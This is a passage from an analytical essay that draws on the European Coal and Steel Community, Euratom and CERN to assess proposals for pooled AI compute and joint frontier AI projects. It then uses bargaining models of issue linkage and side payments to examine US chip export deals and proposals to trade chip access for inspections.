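That would strengthen European authority over AI, not worldwide authority. Rulings of the EU's Court of Justice do not bind American or Chinese courts, and a developer that left the European market would escape most of the Office's authority. A wider treaty could copy the European method by letting companies challenge a refusal of market access before their own national judges, who could then refer questions to a common court. But governments would see the danger this time, and they could easily add a clause to the treaty that prevents such suits. American law already bars private parties from suing on the basis of the World Trade Organization's agreements, and a clause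 in the EU's trade agreement with Canada prevents companies and individuals from relying on it directly in domestic courts.

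## Pooling a strategic technology in coal, atomic energy and AI

The European Court of Justice gained its authority one case at a time. Governments have also tried the more direct method of putting a whole strategic industry under a common body from the start. The six founding members did this with coal and steel in 1951 and with atomic energy in 1957. Both attempts disappointed their founders, but for different reasons, and the differences help in judging current proposals to pool compute or build AI jointly.

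### What the High Authority could do

Under the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), the High Authority had nine members, who decided by majority. Its decisions bound coal and steel firms directly. It also had its own income, from a levy on the firms' output, and needed consent from two-thirds of the Council to raise the levy above 1 per cent of the average value of that output. De Feo (2015), in *A History of Budgetary Powers and Politics in the EU*, calls the levy a tax and asks why the later Communities did not copy it. One likely reason is that governments, which at first did not pay a contribution, could not punish the High Authority by withholding one.

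The High Authority could borrow money and lend it to firms, but otherwise it could mostly only obstruct investment. It could demand to see a firm's plans and give an opinion on them, but it could not order anyone to build a steelworks. If a plan depended on illegal subsidies, an unfavourable opinion was binding, and the firm could then go ahead only with its own money. After consulting the Council, the High Authority could also set maximum prices and, in a crisis, minimum prices. A firm that broke the pricing rules risked a fine of twice the value of the sales, and one that supplied false information risked a fine of 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

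The treaty gave the High Authority more power in a shortage than in a surplus. If governments could not agree unanimously on how to share out coal and steel in a serious shortage, the High Authority would divide the supply among the member states itself. In a surplus, it could impose production quotas only with the Council's agreement, so deadlock among governments prevented it from imposing them. Alter and Steinberg explain that Monnet drafted the treaty with scarcity in mind, because Germany's neighbours feared that they would not get enough coal and steel to rebuild.

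The Dutch had insisted on the Council, made up of ministers, to control the High Authority. Its voting rules protected the large producers. A majority had to include a state that produced at least a fifth of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. If the vote was tied, the High Authority's proposal could pass only if two such states supported it.

Governments and firms could ask the Court to annul High Authority decisions that broke the treaty or exceeded its powers, though the judges could not normally review the Authority's assessment of the economic facts. The Assembly, whose 78 members came from national parliaments, could dismiss the whole High Authority by a two-thirds vote on the Authority's annual report. It never did so, but De Feo finds that the Assembly's influence still grew and that it sometimes made the High Authority change decisions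 already taken.

### The coal crisis of 1959

By the late 1950s Europe had too much coal. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* (1997) attributes the surplus to the spread of oil and to cheaper transatlantic freight, which brought in low-cost American coal. Even the competitive Ruhr mines had unsold stocks, and Belgium's outdated mines in Wallonia were in serious trouble. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a "manifest crisis" so that it could limit production and imports.

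The ministers voted on the High Authority's plan on 14 May 1959. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg voted for it, and France, West Germany and Italy voted against. Laybourn (1959), in *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, noted that the plan would have passed if either France or West Germany had changed sides. Under the voting rule, Italy's support would not have been enough.

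Each opponent had its own reasons. West Germany feared a move towards a centrally controlled economy and, as Time reported, preferred to tax imported coal itself. Italy wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. France complained that cutting its own production to help Belgium would amount to "exporting unemployment into France". Its minister, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, denied that the Council was taking away a power granted by the treaty and said it had only refused permission to use it. He was right about the law, but a body that needs permission to act in every emergency has much less authority than its treaty suggests.

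Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community if the ministers decided nothing. That evening they agreed to raise aid for Belgium's partly unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million and to let Belgium subsidise its coal. They would rather aid Belgium than accept common control of their own mines.

Governments accepted compulsory quotas on about 80 per cent of steel products in 1981, after five years of expensive national rescues had failed. Alter and Steinberg add that ministers were glad to let unelected officials take the blame for closing plants. Even with the quotas in place, governments kept rescuing their own firms, and cheating on prices stopped only when market conditions made it profitable to follow the rules.

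The historian John Gillingham, whom Alter and Steinberg quote, judged the Community's economic impact "slight". But he credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had ruined earlier attempts to reorganise the continent. Both can be true because once the fear of German dominance had faded, governments had little need for a common industrial policy. A body that pooled compute might likewise reassure rivals without much changing how companies build AI.

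### Euratom and the 15,000-megawatt target

In 1955 Monnet hoped that atomic energy would lead the next stage of integration, and he gave it priority over a general common market. His reasons were plausible. The industry was new, so few companies had profits to protect. Atomic energy looked like the energy source of the future, and it seemed too expensive for any one European country to develop alone. He also wanted the members to renounce atomic weapons, but the French parliament would not accept that, so the treaty that created Euratom, the atomic energy community, contained no such ban.

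During the talks, the negotiators asked three experts how much of Europe's growing need for energy nuclear power could meet. CVCE's *The work of the Committee of the Three Wise Men* dates the request to November 1956, when the Suez crisis was disrupting Europe's oil supply. The experts were Louis Armand, the head of the French railways, Franz Etzel, a vice-president of the High Authority, and Francesco Giordani, who had chaired Italy's nuclear research committee. Their report, *A target for Euratom* (1957), proposed that the six countries build 15,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by the end of 1967. Early power reactors produced about 150 megawatts each, so this would have meant building roughly 100 of them in ten years.

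Armand became Euratom's first president, and little more than a year after the report he was saying that the Community would probably miss the target. Governments had not yet discussed it. Some were short of money, France hoped to find oil in the Sahara, and nuclear plants were costing more than planned. Cheap oil and American coal, which were ruining Belgium's mines, also removed much of the reason to hurry. In 1967 the six countries had only a small fraction of the nuclear capacity the three experts had proposed.

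Monnet had also underestimated existing interests. France had run its own atomic energy commission since 1945 and was developing reactors that used natural uranium, which it could mine at home and in its colonies. These reactors also produced plutonium for its weapons programme. According to CVCE, France hoped that Euratom would pool ores and investment and, above all, build a European plant to enrich uranium. France put strategic aims ahead of profit, while its partners wanted electricity at a reasonable price.

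The United States offered those partners a cheaper choice. American reactors used ordinary water and enriched uranium, which the US government could supply from plants it had built for its weapons programme. Euratom signed a cooperation agreement with the United States in November 1958, before it was a year old. CVCE notes that France's partners had no military programmes and were indifferent to the French argument about European independence. France had valued Euratom as a way to avoid dependence on the United States, but Euratom was now helping to bring American reactors into Europe. France built its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte.

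CVCE's *The causes of the failure* reports that European countries gradually turned to imported enriched uranium in the 1960s and that France gave up its natural uranium reactors in 1969, ending the competition between the two designs. Time's *Nuclear Power* called the French system "a technical success but an economic failure". France had therefore resisted a common choice for a decade before making it anyway, and by then national companies had their own arrangements with American suppliers.

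### Disputes over who gets what back

Euratom's joint research suffered from the way governments paid for it. The Euratom Commission had no levy of its own and depended on national contributions. CVCE (1997) describes how each state demanded benefits in proportion to what it paid, a principle known as *juste retour*, or fair return. As a result, the Community spread its money thinly and divided its joint research centre among Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and West Germany. Splitting the centre pleased the host governments, but it was a poor way to compete with a single large American programme.

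France had the most advanced national nuclear programme, so it had the least to gain from sharing and would have been paying to help its neighbours catch up. In 1961 de Gaulle's government declined to renew the term of Euratom's second president, Étienne Hirsch, a Frenchman who had defended the institution's independence.

*How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* dates Euratom's open crisis to 1965 and a phase of stagnation to 1967–1969. The Community then gave up on an industrial policy and a commercial reactor of its own, and concentrated on research in fields such as fusion. Some members later pooled uranium enrichment outside Euratom. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed on one project in 1970, and a French-led group began another in 1973. Joint production was possible once a few countries wanted the same technology and did not have to satisfy everyone else.

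### The inspectors who stayed

Euratom's inspection system still operates, although its industrial plans did not last. Companies that handle nuclear material must declare what they have and what they will use it for. The Commission's inspectors check the records against the material and have a right of access to the sites, data and people concerned. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw the material or put the company under outside management for up to four months. The company can appeal to the European Court.

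Within its field, the system therefore passes all four tests of a binding institution. No AI body intended to be worldwide passes all four. The system covers civilian plants in France, although France has nuclear weapons. The treaty exempts material that a state has set aside for defence, and France would not have joined without that exemption.

Several governments had reasons to want Euratom's inspectors. The United States would not supply enriched uranium without an assurance that nobody would turn it into bombs, and in the 1958 agreement it let Euratom provide that assurance. West Germany's neighbours wanted to know what it was doing with nuclear material, and West Germany preferred a system that treated civilian industry in all six countries alike. Inspection also did not require anyone to choose a reactor design or a site for a laboratory. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty later required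 inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Euratom's members without nuclear weapons then negotiated an arrangement, signed in 1973, that kept Euratom's inspectors working alongside the agency's.

The inspectorate has gained little authority outside nuclear material in more than sixty years, which gives neofunctionalism little support. The inspectorate is a case of encapsulation, but it had real powers from the start. Liberal intergovernmentalism explains it better, because governments delegated what they needed to in order to trust one another and satisfy a supplier. A similar result for AI might be enough for people who mainly want someone to check how chips are used.

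### Four conditions that affected the outcome

The European record suggests four questions to ask about any proposal to pool a technology. The table also includes CERN, the physics laboratory that is the usual model for joint AI projects. The last column covers countries other than the United States and China.

| | Coal and steel | Atomic energy | Particle physics at CERN | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
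| Did an industry exist? | Yes, a large one | Mostly a promise | No industry | Yes, but mainly abroad |
| National champions | In most members | Strongest in France | None | Few, such as Mistral in France |
| Cheap outside supply | American coal | American reactors and fuel | None | American chips; American and Chinese models |
| Military value | High in 1950, then falling | High for France | Very low | High |
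| What lasted | Legal procedures, little industrial policy | Inspection | Joint research | Not yet known |

A common body set up for an existing industry has something to regulate, but it also faces opponents. Governments can agree more easily on an industry that does not exist yet, because each can imagine the future it prefers. When they negotiated Euratom, France imagined independence and its partners imagined cheap electricity, and the treaty did not force them to choose. Governments that plan an AI project for "sovereignty" may be making the same mistake if some mean independence from Washington and others mean lower prices.

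American supplies damaged both European projects. Cheap American coal deepened the 1959 glut and ended France's dependence on the Ruhr, which had been its main economic reason for founding the Community. American uranium then removed the need for a European enrichment plant. A common project is most attractive when its members cannot buy the same thing elsewhere.

CERN avoided most of these difficulties. Twelve states founded it in 1954 to build accelerators that none could easily afford alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so no member could gain a commercial or military lead from them. Even so, in the late 1960s its members argued for years over which country would host the next large accelerator, and finally built it beside the existing laboratory. An AI model that gave its owners an economic advantage would provoke much harder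 arguments.

### The Blueprint for joint development

Under the Oxford-led Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, middle powers would build frontier models together. The economic case for this depends on the high fixed cost of training. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training a model to writing a book, and using it to printing copies. Countries can share the cost of training and then use the model as much as they need.

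This is an advantage over Euratom, because every member could run the same model on its own computers, whereas a reactor could be in only one country. Based on earlier projects, the Blueprint recommends fewer main sites than member states, which would avoid Euratom's scattered laboratories, and a leadership that can act without constant consultation. The Blueprint argues that the project would be worthwhile even if it never reached the frontier, because it would leave behind skilled people, data and computing centres.

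Other parts of the plan could revive the dispute over fair returns. Some members would not get one of the main sites, with its jobs and construction contracts. The Blueprint suggests adapting CERN's system so that licences and access could depend on what each member contributes, but this would encourage each finance ministry to calculate whether it was getting its money back. France would also have to decide whether to share Mistral's expertise with countries that might use it to build competitors. It once faced a similar decision about its nuclear programme.

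The Blueprint concedes in its notes that compute currently means American-made processors. The EU planned five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and it would have to buy most of those chips from American companies. Talent is also less available than the Blueprint's figure suggests. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left for American laboratories years ago, whom the project would have to persuade to return.

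In *The Moonshot*, Leicht accepts that middle powers need access to the frontier and cannot rely on the United States, but argues that they "are not set up" to compete there. He points out that even companies close to the frontier are struggling, and that xAI has been renting its compute to Anthropic. This objection is serious because a group of governments would have to move faster than companies that already have the chips and staff.

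Euratom's history suggests another risk, that members may leave for a better offer. In 1958 Washington undercut a European nuclear industry without having to oppose it, by selling reactors and fuel on good terms. It could do the same with AI by guaranteeing friendly countries access to the best models. So far it has done nearly the opposite, and its restrictions on Anthropic's models have probably strengthened the case for a joint project more than any proposal could. The project would have the best prospects if the US remained an unreliable supplier of models but kept supplying chips, and its members cannot control either.

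### Proposals for a CERN for AI

Several quite different plans are called "CERN for AI". The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* describes a European one that would spend €35 billion over three years. It would have one centre for researchers and between one and five for computers, and its main task would be to make AI trustworthy. The best argument for it is that nobody has yet solved that problem, and companies racing each other have limited time to work on it. Safety research is also more like particle physics than product development is, because its results are useful to everyone and members lose little by sharing them.

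But the plan is also meant to bring economic growth, defence against cyberattacks and a European supply of frontier models, and these aims make it more like Euratom. If the laboratory's best model had commercial or military value, members would want to control who received it. A laboratory that published safety methods and left products to companies would be closer to the real CERN. It would probably also be cheaper, though it would still need access to powerful models to study them.

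When the Commission announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories in February 2025, it compared the plan to a CERN for AI, but the plan is more modest. The gigafactories are meant to offer computing power to companies and researchers, who would train their own models on it. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in hosting them, from 16 member states. In November 2025 it also launched RAISE, a pilot scheme to coordinate AI in scientific research, with €107 million, about 0.3 per cent of the budget that the Centre for Future Generations wanted. Neither measure sets up a common laboratory to build frontier models, so on this evidence the EU was pooling equipment and leaving model development to others.

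In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes a worldwide version that would include companies and eventually take the lead in advanced AI. Its members would first secure chips and data centres, then agree on how to make the technology safe, and only then make it much more capable. He argues that the best security and safety experts now work for competing organisations, and that a project with a large lead would have room to slow down when necessary. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, Forethought also tentatively favours an international project, but worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions.

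Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. The European cases suggest that fitting those interests matters more than detail. Euratom had a detailed treaty, a numerical target and a timetable, but it failed because its members wanted different things. Brundage's plan would require more of its members than Euratom did, since the leading American companies, each of which hopes to win, would have to merge their efforts.

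### A compute organisation with a High Authority

A 2026 proposal modeled on the Coal and Steel Community would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure sites and supervise all advanced AI development there. At first, an independent executive like the High Authority would run the organization so that it could act quickly. Member states could impose a pause against the executive's wishes, and a parliament could dismiss the executive. Compute quotas would gradually come to reflect population and need.

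The best argument for the proposal is that if no country can train an advanced model outside the common sites, no country has to cut corners on safety for fear that another will train one first. A few large sites are also easier to inspect than thousands of small ones, and only a handful of factories make the most advanced chips. The speed of the Schuman Plan is also encouraging, since governments signed the treaty eleven months after Schuman announced the idea.

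The High Authority is a less suitable model for the organisation's later work. It acted quickly when governments agreed, but in 1959 it could not act. The compute organisation would also take physical control of an industry, which no European institution has done. The High Authority never owned a mine or a steelworks. Even Euratom, which legally owns the civilian plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, leaves the material with the companies that use it.

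Its voting rules would be another obstacle. The proposal suggests letting about 30 per cent of the members shut down a dangerous project anywhere. Under a similar rule in 1959, Belgium and the Netherlands could have forced production cuts on France and West Germany. The large producers had made sure that the treaty did not allow this, and it would be hard to persuade the United States to accept such a rule for AI. If negotiators instead applied the actual coal and steel rule to compute, only the United States would pass the 20 per cent threshold, on estimates for late 2025. Every decision would then need American consent but not China's, which would make it hard to persuade China to accept the rule.

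The proposal would put pressure on governments that refuse. Threatened states would announce in advance that they might act against dangerous AI projects, first with trade measures and sabotage and, as a last resort, with missile strikes on data centres. The example of the Coal and Steel Community does not support this part of the plan. As one of the occupying countries, France had real power over West Germany in 1950, but Schuman got his treaty by offering equal membership and an end to one-sided controls.

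A smaller compute organisation, modelled on Euratom's inspectorate, would be easier to join. It would leave chips with their owners, count them, and check that nobody used them for a forbidden training run. The United States could make these inspections a condition of selling advanced chips, as it did with enriched uranium, and a group of buyers could offer to run the inspections jointly. Inspecting chips would be harder than inspecting uranium, because inspectors can weigh nuclear material but would have to work out what a chip had been computing. The condition would also bind only countries that need American chips. France kept its weapons programme out of American control in the 1950s by using its own uranium, and China could avoid inspections by using its own chips.

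## Issue linkage and side payments

Issue linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. For example, the United States would be using it if it sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections. A side payment is money, technology or another benefit given to a state in return for accepting an agreement it would otherwise refuse. European governments have relied on both since the 1950s. Scholars developed the theory for trade, alliances and the oceans, so applying it to AI is mostly inference.

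### Tactical and substantive linkage

A government may link two issues simply because it has leverage on one of them. Between 1969 and 1972, President Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, points out that Nixon refused to do the same with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, although their textiles threatened the same American industry and he had similar leverage over them. Musgrave concludes that a president's freedom to resist linkage may matter more than the ability to force it.

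Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, distinguished such tactical linkage from substantive linkage, in which negotiators join issues because they have come to believe that the issues affect one another. Haas, who had founded neofunctionalism, was by then studying how knowledge changes what governments want. In his account, governments regroup issues into larger packages as they learn more about causes, and a package is most durable when the parties share the reasoning behind it. Sharing that reasoning requires enough agreement among experts. Haas observed that experts had seemed united on nuclear energy in the 1950s and 1960s because the dissenters were few and had no part in making policy.

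Chip sales and inspections are substantively linked, because inspectors cannot check a limit on training without knowing where the chips are. A link between chip sales and soybean purchases would be tactical, because the two issues are unrelated. A tactical link can still produce an agreement, but the side that accepted it under pressure has a strong reason to undo it once the pressure eases.

Haas's example of a bad package was the UN conference on the law of the sea, which bundled fishing, navigation, seabed mining and much else. He called this "premature" packaging by weak states and thought the issues had little in common except that they concerned the sea. A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), calls his description wrong. The outcome partly supports both views. The package did produce a convention in 1982, which now has well over 150 parties. But a package gives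 little leverage over a state that can get the parts it wants without accepting the rest. The United States rejected the convention because of its seabed mining rules, then treated most of the remainder, including the navigation rights it wanted, as customary law that applied anyway.

### How a package can succeed where each issue fails

Most well-known proposals for linkage in the 1970s were attempts to use power on one issue to win on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, added that linkage can benefit both sides. Governments that care about different things can trade across issues, much as people trade goods, and reach agreements that neither issue could support alone.

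Suppose state 1 makes advanced chips and wants inspectors in state 2's data centres. Inspection is worth 5 to state 1, because it worries about what state 2 is building, and -2 to state 2, because it would expose secrets. State 2 also wants to buy chips, which would be worth 6 to state 2 and -3 to state 1, because the sale would increase state 1's security risk.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
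| Inspection alone | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Chip access alone | −3 | +6 | +3 |
| Both together | +2 | +4 | +6 |

State 2 would refuse the first deal and state 1 would refuse the second, but both would accept the package. Neither state has to pay the other, which helps because voters and legislatures dislike paying foreign governments.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, showed that adding an issue can create room for agreement, but can also shift the gains to the more powerful side or prevent an agreement that was within reach. If state 1 insisted on adding a common court, worth 1 to itself but −5 to state 2, the package would be worth 3 to state 1 and −1 to state 2. State 2 would then reject the whole package, including the inspections it had been ready to accept. State 1 could make the deal acceptable again by paying state 2 between 1 and 3, or by dropping the court. Sebenius also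 warned that complexity and the cost of gathering information can undermine a package that looks beneficial in theory.

According to Vaaßen's summary of this literature, Tollison and Willett thought linkage became harder to negotiate when many states or interest groups took part. A deal that trades chips for inspections is therefore more plausible among a few suppliers and buyers than in a convention open to all UN members.

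Packages also need domestic support. Moravcsik argued in the 1990s that governments have trouble linking unrelated issues when a well-organised group would lose, because the winners on the other issue rarely compensate it. In the example, state 1's loss of 3 falls on its armed forces and intelligence agencies, while its chip makers profit from the sales. Whether the government accepts the package may depend on which side it listens to.

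### What a side payment costs

The two states could also agree on inspection alone if state 1 paid state 2 to accept it. State 2 would gain from any payment above 2, and state 1 would gain from any payment below 5. If they bargain as in Nash's model and neither has a better alternative than the status quo, they divide the total gain of 3 equally, and state 1 pays 3.5.

State 2's outside option is what it could gain by rejecting the deal, for example by buying chips from another supplier that doesn't require inspections. As that option improves, state 2 can demand a larger side payment.

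| State 2's outside option | State 1's net gain | State 2's net gain | Payment to state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

When state 2's outside option reaches 3, state 1 gains nothing from a deal and is indifferent to making one. Above 3, no payment that state 1 would make is enough to get state 2 to agree. The deal fails because state 2 no longer needs state 1, even though inspection is still as useful as before. A chip exporter that intends to trade access for inspections therefore does better to negotiate before its customers find or build a substitute.

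### When a linked agreement holds

State 2 might take the chips and then expel the inspectors. Suppose that whenever one state cheats, the other notices one period later and ends the cooperation for good. A state will then keep its side of the deal if

G ≤ δV/(1 − δ).

Here G is what the state gains at once by cheating, and V is what continued cooperation is worth to it in each later period, compared with having no agreement. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much the state values a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. The right-hand side is the present value of all future cooperation.

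Suppose a state would gain 10 (G) by cheating on a limit on training runs and gets 2 (V) from each period of cooperation. With δ at 0.8, future cooperation is worth 8, so the state would cheat. For a chip supply agreement with a G of 2 and a V of 3, future cooperation is worth 12, far more than the state would gain by cheating. If the two governments link the agreements, so that cheating on either ends both, the state could gain at most 12 by cheating but would lose future cooperation worth 20, so both agreements hold.

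The chip agreement has a surplus of 10, more than enough to cover the training limit's shortfall of 2. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, calls such a surplus "slack enforcing power". In his model of two similar countries and unrelated issues, one grand agreement is best because it uses all the slack. The case for linking issues is weaker when cheating on two at once brings an extra reward. This may be true of chips and secret training, because a state that has just received more chips can do more with a secret training run.

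Linkage can also undo an agreement that would have held on its own. If δ is 0.6, the future of the linked deal is worth 7.5, less than the 12 a state could gain by cheating, so the deal fails. The chip agreement alone would have held, since its future would be worth 4.5 and a state could gain only 2 by cheating. With these numbers, linkage helps only if δ is between about 0.71 and 0.83. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* identifies a similar trade-off in who joins. Linking an agreement on a public good, such as a clean environment, to another economic agreement may bring more states into the public-good agreement and fewer into the economic one.

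A state that expects a decisive AI lead will behave as if δ were low, even if its leaders are patient. The formula relies on the threat of losing future cooperation, but a state that has won the race would no longer need its rival's cooperation. Suppose a government has a δ of 0.8 but sees a one in four chance each year that its lead will become decisive. A benefit due next year then counts only if the race is still undecided, so the government's effective δ is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, which is low enough to break the linked deal. A government that fears its rival is about to win would reason similarly, because it would not expect the rival to keep cooperating afterwards.

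Better monitoring helps by reducing G, since a state that inspectors catch within weeks has less time to profit from cheating. Doubt about whether any lead could be decisive also helps, by raising the effective δ.

### The Treaties of Rome as a package

The bargain of 1957 combined industry, agriculture and atomic energy. West Germany wanted a customs union in which its manufacturers could sell freely. French industry feared German competition, but France wanted a protected export market for its farmers and was keener than West Germany on an atomic energy community (Euratom). In 1956 the West German government insisted on accepting Euratom and the common market together or not at all, so that France could not take only Euratom. Euratom later disappointed France, but by then the common market existed.

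France also obtained a side payment for its colonies. The six governments set up a development fund for overseas territories of 581 million units of account, each worth one dollar. France and West Germany each contributed 200 million, and the six reserved about 511 million for territories linked to France.

The treaty promised a common agricultural policy but left its contents for later, so France risked opening its market to German industry and getting nothing for its farmers. The timetable for cutting tariffs protected France. The six were to make the cuts in stages, and every government had to consent before they moved from the first stage to the second at the end of 1961. France withheld its consent until the others agreed on the main farm regulations. They did so on 14 January 1962, after treating the December deadline as if it had not passed. Each side had therefore delivered part of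 its concession before the other had to deliver the rest.

### What Greece and Spain were paid

In 1985 Greece, a member for only four years, could veto the accession of Spain and Portugal, and it feared competition from their farmers. Negotiators reached political agreement on accession on the night of 28 March, but *European Council in Brussels and March Council meetings* (European Community Information Service, 1985) describes the agreement as still at risk from the Greek reservation. Over the next two days the heads of government agreed on aid for the Mediterranean regions, and Greece lifted its reservation.

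The Commission of the European Communities' *The integrated Mediterranean programmes* (1986) gives the price as 6.6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) over seven years, for Greece and parts of Italy and France. The Los Angeles Times' *Greek Demands Eased, Allowing Expansion* gives it as $2.87 billion in aid, about half of it for Greece, plus $1.75 billion in loans. The two totals match at the exchange rate of the time. The new money was less than the total, since about 2.5 billion ECU were loans and a similar sum came from existing Community funds. The newspaper also reported that Prime Minister Andreas Papandreou had settled for less than he first demanded.

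A government can shift its veto threat to the issue where blocking would hurt its partners most. Days before the summit, a member of the House of Lords asked the British government about reports that Greece would block Britain's budget rebate instead of enlargement (Hansard 1985). CVCE's *Council Regulation (EEC) No 2088/85 concerning the integrated Mediterranean programmes* describes the programmes as a response to Greek threats to veto the accession of Spain and Portugal.

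The larger payments followed the Single European Act, under which poorer members would face stronger competition in the internal market. In the Act, governments promised to reduce differences between regions but set no sum. In February 1988 they agreed to double the structural funds, the Community's aid for poorer regions and for training and employment, from roughly 7 billion ECU a year to 14 billion by 1993. The total for 1989 to 1993 was about 64 billion ECU. Jacoby (2006), in *Side Payments over Solidarity*, attributes the growth to pressure from Greece, Spain and Portugal while the Commission was promoting the Act. He treats the funds partly as a side payment, though they also redistributed income and involved regional governments in Community policy.

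Spain led the demand for more money at Maastricht, where governments planned a common currency that would force poorer members to control their budgets. The treaty provided for a Cohesion Fund, and in Edinburgh in December 1992 the heads of government gave it about 15 billion ECU for 1993 to 1999. Only Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain qualified, and Spain received more than half. The fund paid for transport and environmental projects. To encourage budget control, the Community could withhold the money from a government that ran an excessive deficit.

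According to Jacoby, structural fund spending in the four recipient countries averaged 1.6 per cent of national income in 1989, 2.3 per cent in 1993 and 2.9 per cent in 1999. By 1999 it financed almost 13 per cent of all fixed investment in Greece.

The countries that received structural funds came to regard the money as theirs. When the EU prepared to admit ten mostly poor countries, extending the existing rate of aid to them would have cost about 30 billion euros a year, some 85 per cent of the funds. Spain tried to protect its share by linking it to something Germany wanted, a delay of up to seven years before workers from the new members could move freely. The German finance minister, Hans Eichel, considered this blackmail. The old recipients kept most of their benefits, and the EU had to create a special payment so that several of the new members would not start out as net contributors.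 The new members had little leverage because the bargain that created the funds was struck before they joined.

This history offers support for both main theories. Liberal intergovernmentalists see governments paying reluctant members what they could extract in return for agreement. Neofunctionalists can point to Commission president Jacques Delors, whose officials assembled several of the packages, and to regional funds that grew out of a plan for a market. The two accounts are compatible, but the amounts paid matched members' power to veto rather closely.

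### Tests on larger numbers of cases

Clifford Carrubba asked in 1997 why some members received so much more from the Community budget than they paid in. He suspected that the transfers bought consent to further integration. Consistent with this, he found that governments whose voters were less enthusiastic about Europe received more. A government can use a sceptical public to argue that it needs a benefit to show its voters.

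Ordinary voting power could instead explain the finding. Between 1977 and 1999, members with more votes per inhabitant also received more money per inhabitant, which suggests that votes brought in money even when no treaty was at stake. Rubinson also argues that Eurosceptic governments now gain less in budget talks, partly because they are no longer unusual and partly because other members are less willing to reward governments that stay out of common policies.

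The best direct test of linkage concerns military alliances. Earlier studies had mostly examined successful negotiations, so they could not show whether linkage made agreement more likely. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) also includes failed negotiations and compares similar talks with and without an offer of trade concessions. In European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, such an offer raised the probability of agreement by about 36 percentage points.

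In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) also tested whether linked agreements last. The study looked at alliances with buffer states, which lie between two rivals and are so exposed to invasion that their allies are tempted to abandon them. Trade provisions made even these alliances more credible, as the repeated-game argument would predict.

Poast's estimate is impressive, but it may overstate the effect of offering trade, because governments did not offer it at random and those that did may have wanted the alliance more. The result also may not apply to a deal between the United States and China, which are rivals, since allies usually share an enemy. Other evidence on linkage is mixed. Musgrave cites a study in which linkage sped up the opening of agricultural markets, but also research that found little sign of creditors using trade retaliation to make governments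 repay their debts.

### What the United States has asked for in return for chips

The United States introduced its restrictions on chip exports to China in October 2022 to slow China down. They can work as a bargaining tool only if Washington is willing to lift them, because otherwise Beijing has no reason to offer anything in return. American policy has moved between trying to slow China down and using the restrictions to bargain.

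In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that came close to a worldwide linkage scheme. Under the rule, eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips freely, China and other adversaries could buy none, and most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and preferred to bargain with one country at a time.

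The United Arab Emirates was among the first countries to offer concessions for American AI chips. It promised to invest in American data centres and align its security rules with those of the United States, which in November 2025 approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to the Emirati company G42. In August 2025 the EU said in a joint trade statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and would adopt security requirements to keep the technology from leaking.

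The exchange with China has been mostly tactical. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions, to China. It reversed the decision in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to China's supply of rare earth magnets. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25 per cent share. The rule that followed in January 2026 barred military use and required buyers to prevent unauthorised access, but it set no safety standards for the models they trained.

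China has a comparable tool. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. Three weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea. China suspended the new controls for a year, while the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

These deals show that both governments will link chips to other matters, and that Trump can do so quickly because the president largely controls export licences. Washington has been exchanging chip access for minerals, revenue and investment, so it has less to offer for inspections. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 and at first held up purchases of the H200, to protect the market for domestic chips. In the terms of the bargaining example, China was accepting a smaller immediate gain to improve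 its outside option.

Some proposals would use chips to advance AI safety goals. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe suggested that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that do the same, and use their control of the chip supply to keep dangerous systems from spreading. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. The bill targets smuggling, but inspectors could use the same information to check a compute limit. A buyer that accepted such tracking would be making a concession directly connected to the chips it received, which is the kind of substantive linkage Haas expected to last.

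### Market access through certification

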